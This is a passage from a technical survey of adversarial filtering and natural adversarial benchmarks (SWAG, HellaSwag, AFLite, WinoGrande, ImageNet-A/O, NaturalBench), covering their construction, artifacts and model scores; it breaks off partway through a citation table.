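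The best model that Zellers and colleagues tried scored 59.2% on SWAG, while a majority vote of five people scored 88% on a sample of 100 questions. A word-count classifier of the type that had reached 67% on SNLI without premises scored 29%, compared with 25% for guessing. But a stronger network that saw only the endings scored about 43%, so the filtering had left some cues in them. Zellers and colleagues warned that their filter models had used only stylistic features and had probably missed subtler artifacts.

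### BERT and HellaSwag

BERT appeared within months and scored 86.7% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. They trained and tested BERT on altered versions of the questions. It still scored 74.8% when given only the four endings, without the scene. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%, which was higher than the best earlier model's score on the intact questions.

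The problem came largely from the language model that had written the endings. When Zellers and colleagues filtered its endings again, this time with BERT as the filter model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. Filtering can only select from the endings a generator produces, and the 2018 endings differed too much from human writing for filtering to bring BERT down to chance. With endings from GPT, a newer language model, the same procedure pushed BERT's accuracy below 30%.

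HellaSwag used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The WikiHow questions use two-sentence endings because people had little chance to notice a mistake in one generated sentence, while three made the wrong endings too easy for BERT to detect. One question draws on an article about what drivers should do at a red light, and in a wrong ending they stop for no more than two seconds.

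The filtered video captions also needed human checks. Before these checks, BERT scored 25.5% on the captions, but people scored only 60% because many of the generated endings were reasonable. Workers replaced such endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94%. BERT's score also rose, reaching 51.7% on the captions in the final test set. Some of its earlier errors had apparently been on questions with more than one good answer.

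| Accuracy | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| ESIM with ELMo, the best model of early 2018 | 59.2 | 33.3 |
| BERT-Large | 86.7 | 47.3 |
| People | 88 | 95.6 |

BERT-Large was used to filter HellaSwag, yet it still scored highest of the models tested. The wrong endings that were hard for BERT-Large were even harder for the weaker models, so the difficulty clearly transferred between models. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, so training on the older dataset helped little on the newer one.

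Zellers and colleagues also extrapolated from the 2019 trend and estimated that, without better methods, reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours on a single graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years. Methods and hardware have since improved, and later models have come much closer to the human score. Researchers still use the test, and *General Decision Models* (2026) includes 200 HellaSwag questions in a comparison of current models such as GPT-6-Sol.

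### What a high HellaSwag score measures

Newer models have revealed faults in HellaSwag's wrong endings, much as BERT did in SWAG's. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to label faults in all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of its labels with human ones. The model marked spelling or grammar mistakes among the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions, but in only 24.1% of the right endings. In 85.1% of questions, it labelled at least one wrong ending as absurd whatever the context, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It labelled 8.0% of questions as having several correct endings.

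They then repeated the test of removing the context. On average, about 68% of models' answers stayed the same, but this includes repeated wrong answers, so the accuracies are easier to interpret. When the researchers scored each ending by the probability the model assigned to it, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chose the right ending for about 87% of questions with the context and 65% without it. Qwen 2.5, at the same size, got about 92% right with the context and 70% without it when it could compare all four endings. The context helps, but a model can score well above the 25% expected from guessing by avoiding badly written endings. Models may also have memorised the questions, since HellaSwag has been public since 2019. Chizhov and colleagues consider memorisation unlikely to be the main cause, partly because models often repeated their wrong answers.

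Removing the faulty questions seems to change models' scores more than their ranking. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 openly available models on HellaSwag and on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version with about 1,500 of the original questions. The models ranked in much the same order on both. GoldenSwag scores were also no better than HellaSwag scores at predicting how models did on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge, such as keeping track of someone's false belief. The models were all from older families, so the result may not extend to the strongest current ones.

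Another check is to test the same knowledge with different questions. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote 1,600 English and Chinese questions in seven ways, for example by asking what somebody will *not* do next. On the English questions, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 72.0% to 47.8%, while people stayed at about 96%. Across 41 models, accuracy on the negated questions averaged only 9%, far below chance, because models kept choosing the ending that fit the scene, which was still among the options. Jia and Liang had found the same weakness, called overstability, in reading systems. The models tested are from GPT-4o's generation, so these figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

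### AFLite: removing whole examples

Generating and replacing wrong answers works only for multiple-choice questions, and retraining BERT in every round takes a lot of compute. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, which needs less compute. It removes whole examples from an existing dataset and leaves the rest exactly as people wrote them.

A large set of Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a word refers to, needed adversarial filtering. In "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Pairing sentences this way is meant to keep models from answering by word association, but the pairs written by paid workers still contained patterns. In one discarded pair, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very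 weak or very strong. A model can match the negative word "weak" to the less flattering description, climbing only beginner walls, without knowing anything about climbing.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out the mathematics behind AFLite and applied it to other datasets. A network first turns each example $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, its features. A simple classifier, usually a linear one, then tries to predict the label from those numbers. Take a set of examples $S$, hold out a random part $T$ of fixed size, train the classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on $T$. The representation bias of $S$ is the average result over all possible choices of $T$:

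$$\mathcal{R}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathrm{acc}(M_{S\setminus T},\,T)\big]$$

$M_{S\setminus T}$ is the classifier trained on everything in $S$ except $T$. If $\mathcal{R}(S)$ is high, the features give the labels away so plainly that a simple classifier can pick up the pattern from some examples and use it on others. The ideal filtered dataset is the subset of the original data $D$, with at least $n$ examples, that has the lowest representation bias:

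$$\underset{S\subseteq D,\ |S|\ge n}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{R}(S)$$

Nobody can compute this directly for a real dataset because there are too many subsets. Even with 50 examples, there are more than 100 trillion ways to choose 25.

The way round this is to divide the bias among the individual examples. The predictability score $\tilde p(i)$ of example $i$ is the share of times that the classifier gets it right when it is in the held-out part. Each accuracy in the formula for $\mathcal{R}(S)$ is an average over the $|T|$ examples in $T$, and each example has a chance of $|T|/|S|$ of being in $T$. Multiplying this chance by the example's weight of $1/|T|$ gives every example the same weight, $1/|S|$, so

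$$\mathcal{R}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\tilde p(i)$$

The representation bias is the mean predictability score. (The paper includes the factor $1/|S|$ in the score, but its algorithm omits it.) Removing the examples with the highest scores should therefore lower the bias, although each removal also changes the training data and thus the scores of the remaining examples.

AFLite removes examples greedily. In each round, it trains classifiers on many random splits, estimates every example's score, and removes up to $k$ of the highest-scoring examples that reach a threshold $\tau$. It repeats this with new classifiers on the remaining examples until fewer than $k$ reach the threshold or the set has shrunk to the target size. For SNLI, each round used 64 splits with 50,000 training examples each, a threshold of 0.75, and at most 10,000 removals.

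### A worked example with five items

Suppose a dataset has five hypotheses, four of which contain the word "nobody". The scores are invented. The threshold is 0.75, and AFLite may remove two items per round.

| Item | Contains "nobody" | Label | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | contradiction | 1.0 | removed |
| B | yes | contradiction | 0.9 | removed |
| C | yes | contradiction | 0.8 | 0.6 |
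| D | no | neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | yes | entailment | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In round 1, the representation bias is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.68. Items A, B and C all reach the threshold, but AFLite removes only the top two. Without them, the data links "nobody" with contradiction less strongly, so the classifiers get C right less often and E right more often. The bias falls to (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.50, no item reaches the threshold, and the procedure stops.

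Removing everything above the threshold at once would also have removed item C. The only remaining "nobody" would then have been in an entailment example, making the word a cue for that label, which is the problem Gururangan and colleagues described. Removing items in small steps reduces this risk. The example also shows that AFLite is milder than a failure screen, since it keeps item C even though the classifiers get it right more than half the time.

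Le Bras and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with known spurious features. The points of two classes lay in concentric rings, which no straight line can separate, and three-quarters of the points also had extra numbers that revealed their class. A linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% after it, so it could no longer rely on the extra numbers. A classifier that could draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%, but it fell from 83.8% to 70.7% when the rings were closer together. Filtering can therefore make a dataset harder even for a model that can learn the real pattern.

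### WinoGrande after filtering

AFLite reduced WinoGrande from about 47,000 questions to 12,282. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. Given only the words near the blank, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Chizhov and colleagues later found that a newer model, Gemma 3 12B, also did no better than guessing when it saw only the two possible answers. WinoGrande is therefore much harder than HellaSwag to answer without the context, mainly because its answers are too short to contain clumsy phrasing.

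RoBERTa's score of 79.1% depended on training examples that AFLite had removed. The full training set has 40,938 questions, including the discarded ones. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the 9,248 filtered questions, it did no better than chance, whereas a mixed sample of 10,234 questions gave 74.7%. The model must have learned something from the discarded questions that also helped on the filtered test, so they cannot have contained only cues that filtering had made useless. This result is less surprising given the definition of representation bias, because AFLite looks for a set in which learning from one part does not help with another, and such a set makes poor training data.

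AFLite also split many twins by removing one sentence and keeping the other. The original paper reports that about a third of the questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. Without its twin, a question no longer tests whether a model responds to the changed word.

Scores have since come close to the human level. By early 2022 the UNICORN system had reached 91.2%, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5%. Paraphrasing the sentences, as *WinoWhat* does, changed the ranking of models more than any other revision Gevers and Daelemans tested.

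### SNLI before and after

Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI with features from three networks of increasing strength, then trained and tested models on the remaining examples. The human scores come from the five labels on each SNLI validation pair.

| Accuracy on SNLI | Training pairs | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, no premise | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 550,000 | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
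| Random subset for training | 92,000 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 88.1 |
| Filtered with ESIM and GloVe | 138,000 | 78.9 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Filtered with BERT | 109,000 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa lost 30.0 points in the strictest version. Training it on an equally small random sample lowered its score by only 4.3 points, so little of the loss comes from having less training data. The rest comes from which pairs the filtering kept in the training and test sets.

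RoBERTa still lost 13.7 points on the version filtered with ESIM, a much older model that scores well below RoBERTa on the original task. This drop suggests that RoBERTa relied partly on the same cues as ESIM, or on easy pairs of the same kind.

Filtering in repeated rounds also lowered RoBERTa's score to 62.6%, compared with 72.1% when one model removed the most predictable pairs in a single step and left a set of the same size.

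Human performance fell by 10.3 points, about a third of RoBERTa's drop. RoBERTa began 4.5 points ahead of people and ended 15.2 behind, a difference that could not be seen on the ordinary test. But the human drop also means that the filtered set has more pairs on which people disagree, and some of their labels may be wrong. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can also remove pairs that are easy for good reasons. One discarded pair said that a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, with the hypothesis "A man smiles", which a model can label correctly by doing the task as intended. AFLite kept a pair about people throwing tomatoes at each other, with the hypothesis that they are having a food fight.

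Filtering may also leave some cues in place. RoBERTa still scored 48.5% on the most strictly filtered version when given only the hypotheses. This score cannot be compared with the 34% baseline for the original data, because the filtered set contains many more neutral pairs than contradictions, and a model can score higher by favouring the most common label.

### Whether filtered data train better models

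Le Bras and colleagues also claim that models trained on filtered data generalise better to data from other sources. To test this, they compared a larger filtered version of SNLI, with 182,000 pairs, to the full dataset and to a random sample of the same size as the filtered version.

The strongest support comes from HANS, a test built to detect models that rely on overlapping words. A typical example would pair "The judge thanked the lawyer" with "The lawyer thanked the judge", which uses the same words but does not follow from the first sentence.

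| RoBERTa's accuracy on other tests | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: same words, different order | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS: hypothesis is a stretch of the premise | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS: hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Diagnostics: world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Diagnostics: who did what to whom | 72.6 | – | 69.9 |
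| Stress test: irrelevant additions | 73.5 | – | 72.0 |
| Stress test: typing errors | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

Training on a third of the data gave better results on HANS than training on all of it. However, the reported HANS scores cover only cases in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, so any model that is more reluctant to answer "entailment" will do better. If the larger filtered set also contains a high share of neutral pairs, that could explain part of the gain. On the other tests, the filtered data did about as well as the full data, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

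They also tried Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool models. After further training on each round's own data, the model first trained on filtered SNLI scored 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8% on the three rounds, while the model first trained on all of SNLI scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1%. The model that started from filtered data did substantially better in the first round and slightly better in the others, but the researchers ran this comparison only once.

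### The same algorithm on photographs

AFLite needs only features and labels, so it works on images without modification. Le Bras and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7, then one of the best image classifiers, on a fifth of ImageNet, used it to compute features, and filtered the dataset down to 40% of its images. The remaining pictures were more varied, including a cocoon in the monarch butterfly class and chickadees in unusual poses.

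EfficientNet-B7 scored 63.5% when trained and tested on the filtered images, compared with 84.4% on the full dataset. Training it on a random 40% of the dataset gave 78.8%, so less than a third of the 20.9-point drop can come from the smaller training set. ResNet-50 fell further, from 79.2% to 50.1%. The paper gives no human score for the filtered photographs, which makes it harder to tell than with SNLI how much of the drop comes from images that people would also find unclear.

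To test generalisation, the researchers used ImageNet-A, the collection of real photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues had selected because they fooled a classifier.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all of ImageNet | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| Trained on a random 40% | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Trained on the filtered 40% | 7.2 | 10.4 |

The larger network scored 1.9 points higher when trained on the images kept by the filter than on an equal number of random ones. But training on the full dataset gave 20.6%, about twice the score from the filtered images. The paper's claim of better generalisation therefore holds for images only when the size of the training set is fixed. Someone who already has all of ImageNet and wants a model that handles such photographs would lose 10.2 points by filtering it, because the discarded 60% helped the network more than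 the cues in it hurt.

Le Bras and colleagues suggest that the image results differ from the text results because of pretraining. RoBERTa had already learned a great deal from other text before training on SNLI, so it could do without two-thirds of the pairs. Their image networks had no comparable pretraining and had to learn what objects look like from ImageNet itself.

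## ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O: unmodified images that fool classifiers

Le Bras and colleagues tested their image networks on ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and colleagues built with a much harsher filter than AFLite. Hendrycks and colleagues call its photographs natural because they are "real-world, unmodified, and naturally occurring". The photographs are adversarial because the filter kept only those that a model got wrong.

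In threat-model terms, the attacker can submit any photograph but cannot alter it. As with unrestricted adversarial examples, there is no labelled original, so people have to check what each picture shows. A photograph is adversarial only for particular models, since a better model may classify it correctly. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021), one of the dataset's creators, also calls the pictures "hard-negative examples", a name that does not suggest an attacker.

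### Choosing the photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues first described the dataset in July 2019 and published an expanded paper in 2021. They built it in five steps:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be an egregious error. Taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is forgivable, but taking a Persian cat for a candle is not. They also avoided rare classes, common backdrops such as "valley", and products that had changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod".
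2. They downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, where people post and identify wildlife, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. Labels and tags supplied by users indicated the likely class. Search engines often rank pictures with neural networks of their own, which could hide the pictures that networks find difficult, and user labels reduce that risk.
3. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on the pictures. One had received extra training on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet network restricted to those 200 answers. Each classified ten crops of every picture. The researchers discarded the picture if either network got any crop right, or gave the true class more than 15% confidence.
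4. Some errors, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were very common. The researchers therefore allowed each confusion at most 15 times in a shortlist.
5. They selected pictures from the shortlist by hand, looking for good photographs that showed a single class and had the right label.

Step 3 is a strict failure screen, because a picture stays only if all twenty attempts to classify it fail.

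For the dragonfly class, the researchers downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist. A basic filter left 8,925, and the shortlist contained 1,452. The shortlist had at most 15 pictures for each wrong label, so the dragonflies on it must have received at least 97 different wrong labels. The researchers kept 80 pictures, about one in a thousand of the downloads, and noted that they could have chosen hundreds more. The finished dataset has 7,500 photographs, an average of 37.5 per class.

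### Transfer to other networks

The ResNet-50 used as a filter scores 0% on ImageNet-A by design, so its score does not measure how hard the images are. Evidence of their difficulty comes from networks that played no part in selecting them. Random guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5% accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, trained afresh | 2.17% |
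| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.59% |
| DeiT-small | 19.0% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

DenseNet-121 correctly classifies roughly 90% of ordinary pictures of the same classes, but it lost nearly all of that accuracy on ImageNet-A. The newly trained ResNet-50, which has the same design as the filter networks but different learned parameters, scored only about two percentage points higher than they did, so the failures are not specific to one training run.

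The DeiT networks are vision transformers, which do not use convolution, the operation at the core of ResNet-50. Even the larger one misclassified more than 70% of the pictures, but it did far better than ResNet-50, so part of the difficulty is probably specific to networks that resemble those used to filter the images. Adversarial NLI had the same problem, because its examples were hardest for models related to the one the writers had tried to fool.

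Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that human accuracy on ImageNet-A is about 90%. This rough figure suggests that most of the photographs are valid examples, but some may have the wrong label or be impossible for people to identify.

The researchers also measured the distribution shift between ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet pictures. The Fréchet inception distance between the two was about 50, whereas two large samples from one source would score close to zero. The distance depends on sample size, so this figure cannot be compared with the 94.7 that Collins and colleagues report. It is also calculated from a neural network's internal features. Since the researchers chose these photographs because networks misclassified them, some of the distance may reflect those errors instead of a real difference in content.

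### Pictures with no right answer

Every ImageNet-A photograph belongs to one of the classes the classifier was trained on. ImageNet-O, which the 2021 paper also introduces, consists of 2,000 images that belong to none of them. The researchers took images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and removed those in the 1,000 training classes. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the 1,000. ImageNet-O's classes include "photosphere", the visible surface of the sun, and "verdigris", the green coating that forms on copper.

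These images test anomaly detection, the task of identifying inputs unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary classifier has to return one of its labels, so low confidence is the only sign that an input is unfamiliar. Basart points out that a medical system could use this signal to send a faulty input back or pass it to a doctor.

To score a classifier, the researchers mix the 2,000 anomalies with the 10,000 ordinary validation images from 200 ImageNet classes and rank all 12,000 from least to most confident. Suppose that someone works down this list, flagging each image as an anomaly. At any point, precision is the share of flagged images that really are anomalies, and recall is the share of all anomalies flagged so far. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%. In a random one, a sixth of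 the flagged images are anomalies at every point, so the chance level is

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000+10{,}000}\approx 16.7\%$$

ResNet-50's AUPR was 16.2%, so ranking images by its confidence was no better for finding the anomalies than ordering them at random. If the network had been more confident about every anomaly than about every ordinary image, its AUPR would have been only about 9%.

Other networks also scored poorly on ImageNet-O, even though the researchers selected its images for ResNet-50's high confidence. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1%, and the best network tested, DeiT-base, reached only 24.8%. Replacing confidence with other warning signs did not help much. Using the network's largest raw output, before its conversion into a probability, changed DenseNet-121's score from 16.1% to 15.8% and a larger network's from 20.5% to 20.6%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50's score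 to 21.86%, but that collection overlaps with ImageNet-O, so the network may have trained on some of the test images.

### How the classifiers fail

In several examples, including the candle that ResNet-50 classified as a jack-o'-lantern, a classifier predicts an object whose defining parts are missing from the image. Hendrycks and colleagues group the other errors by their apparent causes.

Some errors seem to come from colour and texture. A network labelled one dragonfly a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. A network that had confidently labelled one photograph a banana classified it correctly when only the colours were changed.

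Classifiers also appear to make errors because they rely on spurious background cues. Besides the wood, snow and hummingbird feeders mentioned earlier, they linked leafy branches with capuchin monkeys and dumpsters with garbage trucks.

Classifiers also overgeneralise, applying a pattern far beyond the class it came from. They often predict "sundial" for images with a shadow on the ground, "rocking chair" for thick crossing bars, and "harvestman", a long-legged relative of the spiders, for many thin lines. They also often label cars and vans as limousines, partly because the test's 200 classes include neither cars nor vans.

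Classifiers' predictions can also be unstable. In a sequence of a swimming alligator, the predicted class changed erratically from frame to frame. Classifiers labeled other alligator pictures "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". A smaller share of the dataset consists of photographs that are out of focus or whose subject is partly hidden by fog or plants.

These categories are useful descriptions, but the researchers chose the examples to illustrate them and did not count how many of the 7,500 photographs belong to each. Most of the explanations are also guesses based on looking at the picture. Basart's dissertation adds heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the parts of the image that raised or lowered an answer's score. A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on the background, but not that the classifier would have been right without it.

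### Testing the background explanation

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tested whether backgrounds caused these errors. They first compared ImageNet and ImageNet-A pictures of stingrays and red foxes. In ImageNet-A, the animals often took up less of the picture and had more clutter around them. Some stingrays were lying on the shore or leaping through the air, whereas those in ImageNet were mostly in water.

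The researchers then made heatmaps for 100 random ImageNet-A photographs, using the network ResNeXt-50. The network classified six correctly. In about 70% of its errors, the area that supported the wrong answer did not overlap the object. It called one lynx a park bench, apparently because of the wooden bridge under the animal.

For a more direct test, ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the researchers gave the classifiers only the contents of the box. They dropped 127 photographs that contained objects from several classes or an object the volunteers could not recognise even when told its label.

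| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% |

AdvProp is a training method that uses noise-altered images as extra examples. EfficientNet-B7 scores much higher here than the 20.6% Le Bras and colleagues report, possibly because the two groups trained it differently or used different image sizes.

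ResNet-50's gain may overstate the benefit of cropping. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any large change to them could have raised its score. Selection explains less of the gain for ResNeXt-101, which was not used to filter the photographs and still improved by 29 points. Cropping therefore does help, but it recovers only about a third of the accuracy ResNeXt-101 loses on these photographs, assuming it classifies about 90% of ordinary ones correctly.

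Cropping also makes the object larger, because the classifier stretches the contents of the box to its usual input size. To separate this effect from that of removing the background, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 smaller inputs that kept each object at roughly its original size. For example, if an object measured 107 by 73 pixels in the full picture, the cropped version went in at 112 by 112 pixels instead of 224 by 224. ResNet-50's accuracy on these inputs was 16.94%. They attribute the gain up to this accuracy mainly to removing the background, and the remaining 8.23 points mainly to the larger object.

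The results also varied with object size. In 2,140 photographs, nearly 30% of the total, the object spanned more than half the width or height of the frame, and the size-controlled crop gave an accuracy of only 11.92%. These photographs have less background to remove, so whatever causes the error is more likely to be in the object itself, such as an unusual pose or something partly covering it. Input size mattered more for small objects. In the 868 photographs where the object spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the frame, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%. For many of these, the network may have had too few pixels to identify the object.

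A more practical version of the experiment used an object detector, which locates objects as well as naming them. A detector built on ResNeXt-101 reached 22.31%, compared with 7.43% for the classifier alone at the same image size. The best combination, built on EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, reached 53.95%, up from 44.70%. The detectors had also learned from about 88,500 images with boxes drawn around objects, so some of their advantage may come from that extra information. Even the best detector scored well below the 83.7% that a larger classifier had already reached with a lot of extra training data.

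*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports a much smaller effect. Showing a standard ResNet-50 only the foregrounds of ImageNet-A raised its accuracy by 2.8 points. Images without backgrounds are unusual, which may have reduced the gain. Cropping may also help by centring the object. Both experiments found that backgrounds contribute to the errors, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers remove them.

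Li and colleagues also built ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 images in which the background interferes less. To make it, they removed photographs with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could classify after cropping. They then cropped the rest so that objects took up about as much space as they usually do in ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on this set.

To obtain a human score, they trained four people on the 200 classes and required at least 90% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The two who passed scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus. The human lead over the best network was nearly 30 points, and much of that gap must come from the objects themselves. But 47 of the 600 pictures were missed by both people, and the networks also did worse on pictures that people missed. Some of the difficulty evidently comes from the photographs or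 their labels and would affect any viewer.

### Pairing photographs with questions

*NaturalBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea of natural adversarial examples to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. It applies the term to pairs of images and questions that people find easy but models get wrong.

Models can often answer questions about images without being given the images. In MME, an older test, the answer to whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting is "yes" 97.5% of the time. Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers from each of six such tests, without images, and tested it on the other half. It scored well above chance and sometimes matched a model that was given the images. SNLI had the same weakness, since a classifier could often predict the right label without the premise.

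NaturalBench prevents this by grouping two photographs with two questions, so that the right answers alternate:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | yes | no |
| Photograph B | no | yes |

One question is whether two people are looking in the same direction. The answer is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other, so a model can't work it out from the wording alone. GPT-3.5 without images did no better than chance on this test, even after training on half of it.

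To find suitable pairs of photographs, the researchers started with captioned collections and used models that match images with text, such as CLIP. Such a model gives a score $S(i,t)$ for how well caption $t$ fits image $i$. They kept two captioned images, $(i_0,t_0)$ and $(i_1,t_1)$, when

$$\min\big(S(i_0,t_0),S(i_1,t_1)\big)<\max\big(S(i_0,t_1),S(i_1,t_0)\big)$$

This means at least one wrong pairing scores higher than a right one, which tends to happen when the photographs look alike. In one collection, this produced about 2,000 pairs, and annotators discarded about 800 in which a caption fitted both pictures. ChatGPT then used the two captions to write questions with opposite answers. Two people answered each question from the photograph, and the researchers kept it only if both gave the intended answer. They collected 7,600 image-question pairs in English and 2,400 in Chinese and Hindi.

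The photographs are therefore natural in the same sense as those in ImageNet-A, but a language model wrote the questions. The selection was also less strict. The researchers kept questions that a vision-language model could answer, so many of the items are not adversarial for the models tested. The test is not fully independent of those models, because many of them use a version of CLIP to process images. A model that relies on CLIP is at a disadvantage when CLIP cannot tell two photographs apart.

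Ordinary accuracy scores each of the four answers separately. Question accuracy counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for both photographs, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be correct. A model that always says "yes" gets 50% on ordinary accuracy and zero on the other two. The scores below come from the June 2025 revision of *NaturalBench*, and stronger models have come out since.

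| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 79.9% | 61.3% | 36.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

Group accuracy makes the gap between people and models look larger. For o3, the gap is 37.0 points by group but 11.4 by single answer. o3 gets 86.1% of single answers right, so if its errors were independent, it would get all four answers right in 0.861⁴, or about 55%, of groups, which is almost exactly what it scored. The same calculation gives 22.5% for LLaVA-1.5, but it scored only 14.8% because it often gave the same answer for both photographs.

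The researchers tested how much this habit matters by adjusting the threshold at which a model switches between its two possible answers, so that it had to answer differently for the two photographs. GPT-4o's question accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%. The model could nearly always identify which photograph fitted "yes" better, but without the adjustment it often failed to answer correctly for both. The adjusted task is easier, however, because the model is given information that a user could not provide, that the two answers differ, which raises the score for guessing from 25% to 50%.

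*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found the same tendency in three LLaVA models. Their accuracy on NaturalBench fell by 22 to 37 points when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without seeing it. That answer was mostly a default "yes" or "no" rather than a reflection of knowledge about the object. Covering the object in grey changed the models' preference about as much as covering everything else, so the errors do not fit the simple explanation that the background overrides the object.

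In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) used the same groups of four to check whether a model's answers are consistent. They turned the questions into statements and asked the model to choose which of two statements fits a photograph, or which of two photographs fits a statement. They compared these choices with the model's separate yes-or-no answers. Across several tests of 11 open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, consistency was well below accuracy. The measure needs no answer key, which makes it useful for new tasks, but a model that consistently matched each statement with the wrong photograph would also score well.

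## How much the image work took from the text work

The founding papers on text came before ImageNet-A, which appeared in July 2019. Jia and Liang published their distracting sentences in July 2017; Zhao, Dua and Singh published *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that October; and Zellers and colleagues introduced adversarial filtering in August 2018. This order doesn't prove that image researchers took the idea from language researchers. They may not have read the earlier papers, or may have read them only after building their own dataset. The text research inspired ImageNet-A only if the people who built the dataset knew of that research before July 2019 and it affected what they built.

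### Three versions of the ImageNet-A paper

In the related-work section of the July 2019 version, Hendrycks and colleagues discussed no language research. One of their 47 references concerns language processing, but it is about whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For the idea of attacking a model without a norm bound, they cited three works on images and security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that real attackers seldom need tiny perturbations. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any clear picture. Song and colleagues generated adversarial pictures from scratch.

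A January 2020 revision calls adversarial filtering in language research "parallel work". The March 2021 version cites six works on filtered language data, describes them as concurrent, and credits the filtering technique to a 1995 thesis by Kah Kay Sung.

| Cited in the ImageNet-A paper | July 2019 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues, Brown and colleagues, Song and colleagues | yes | no |
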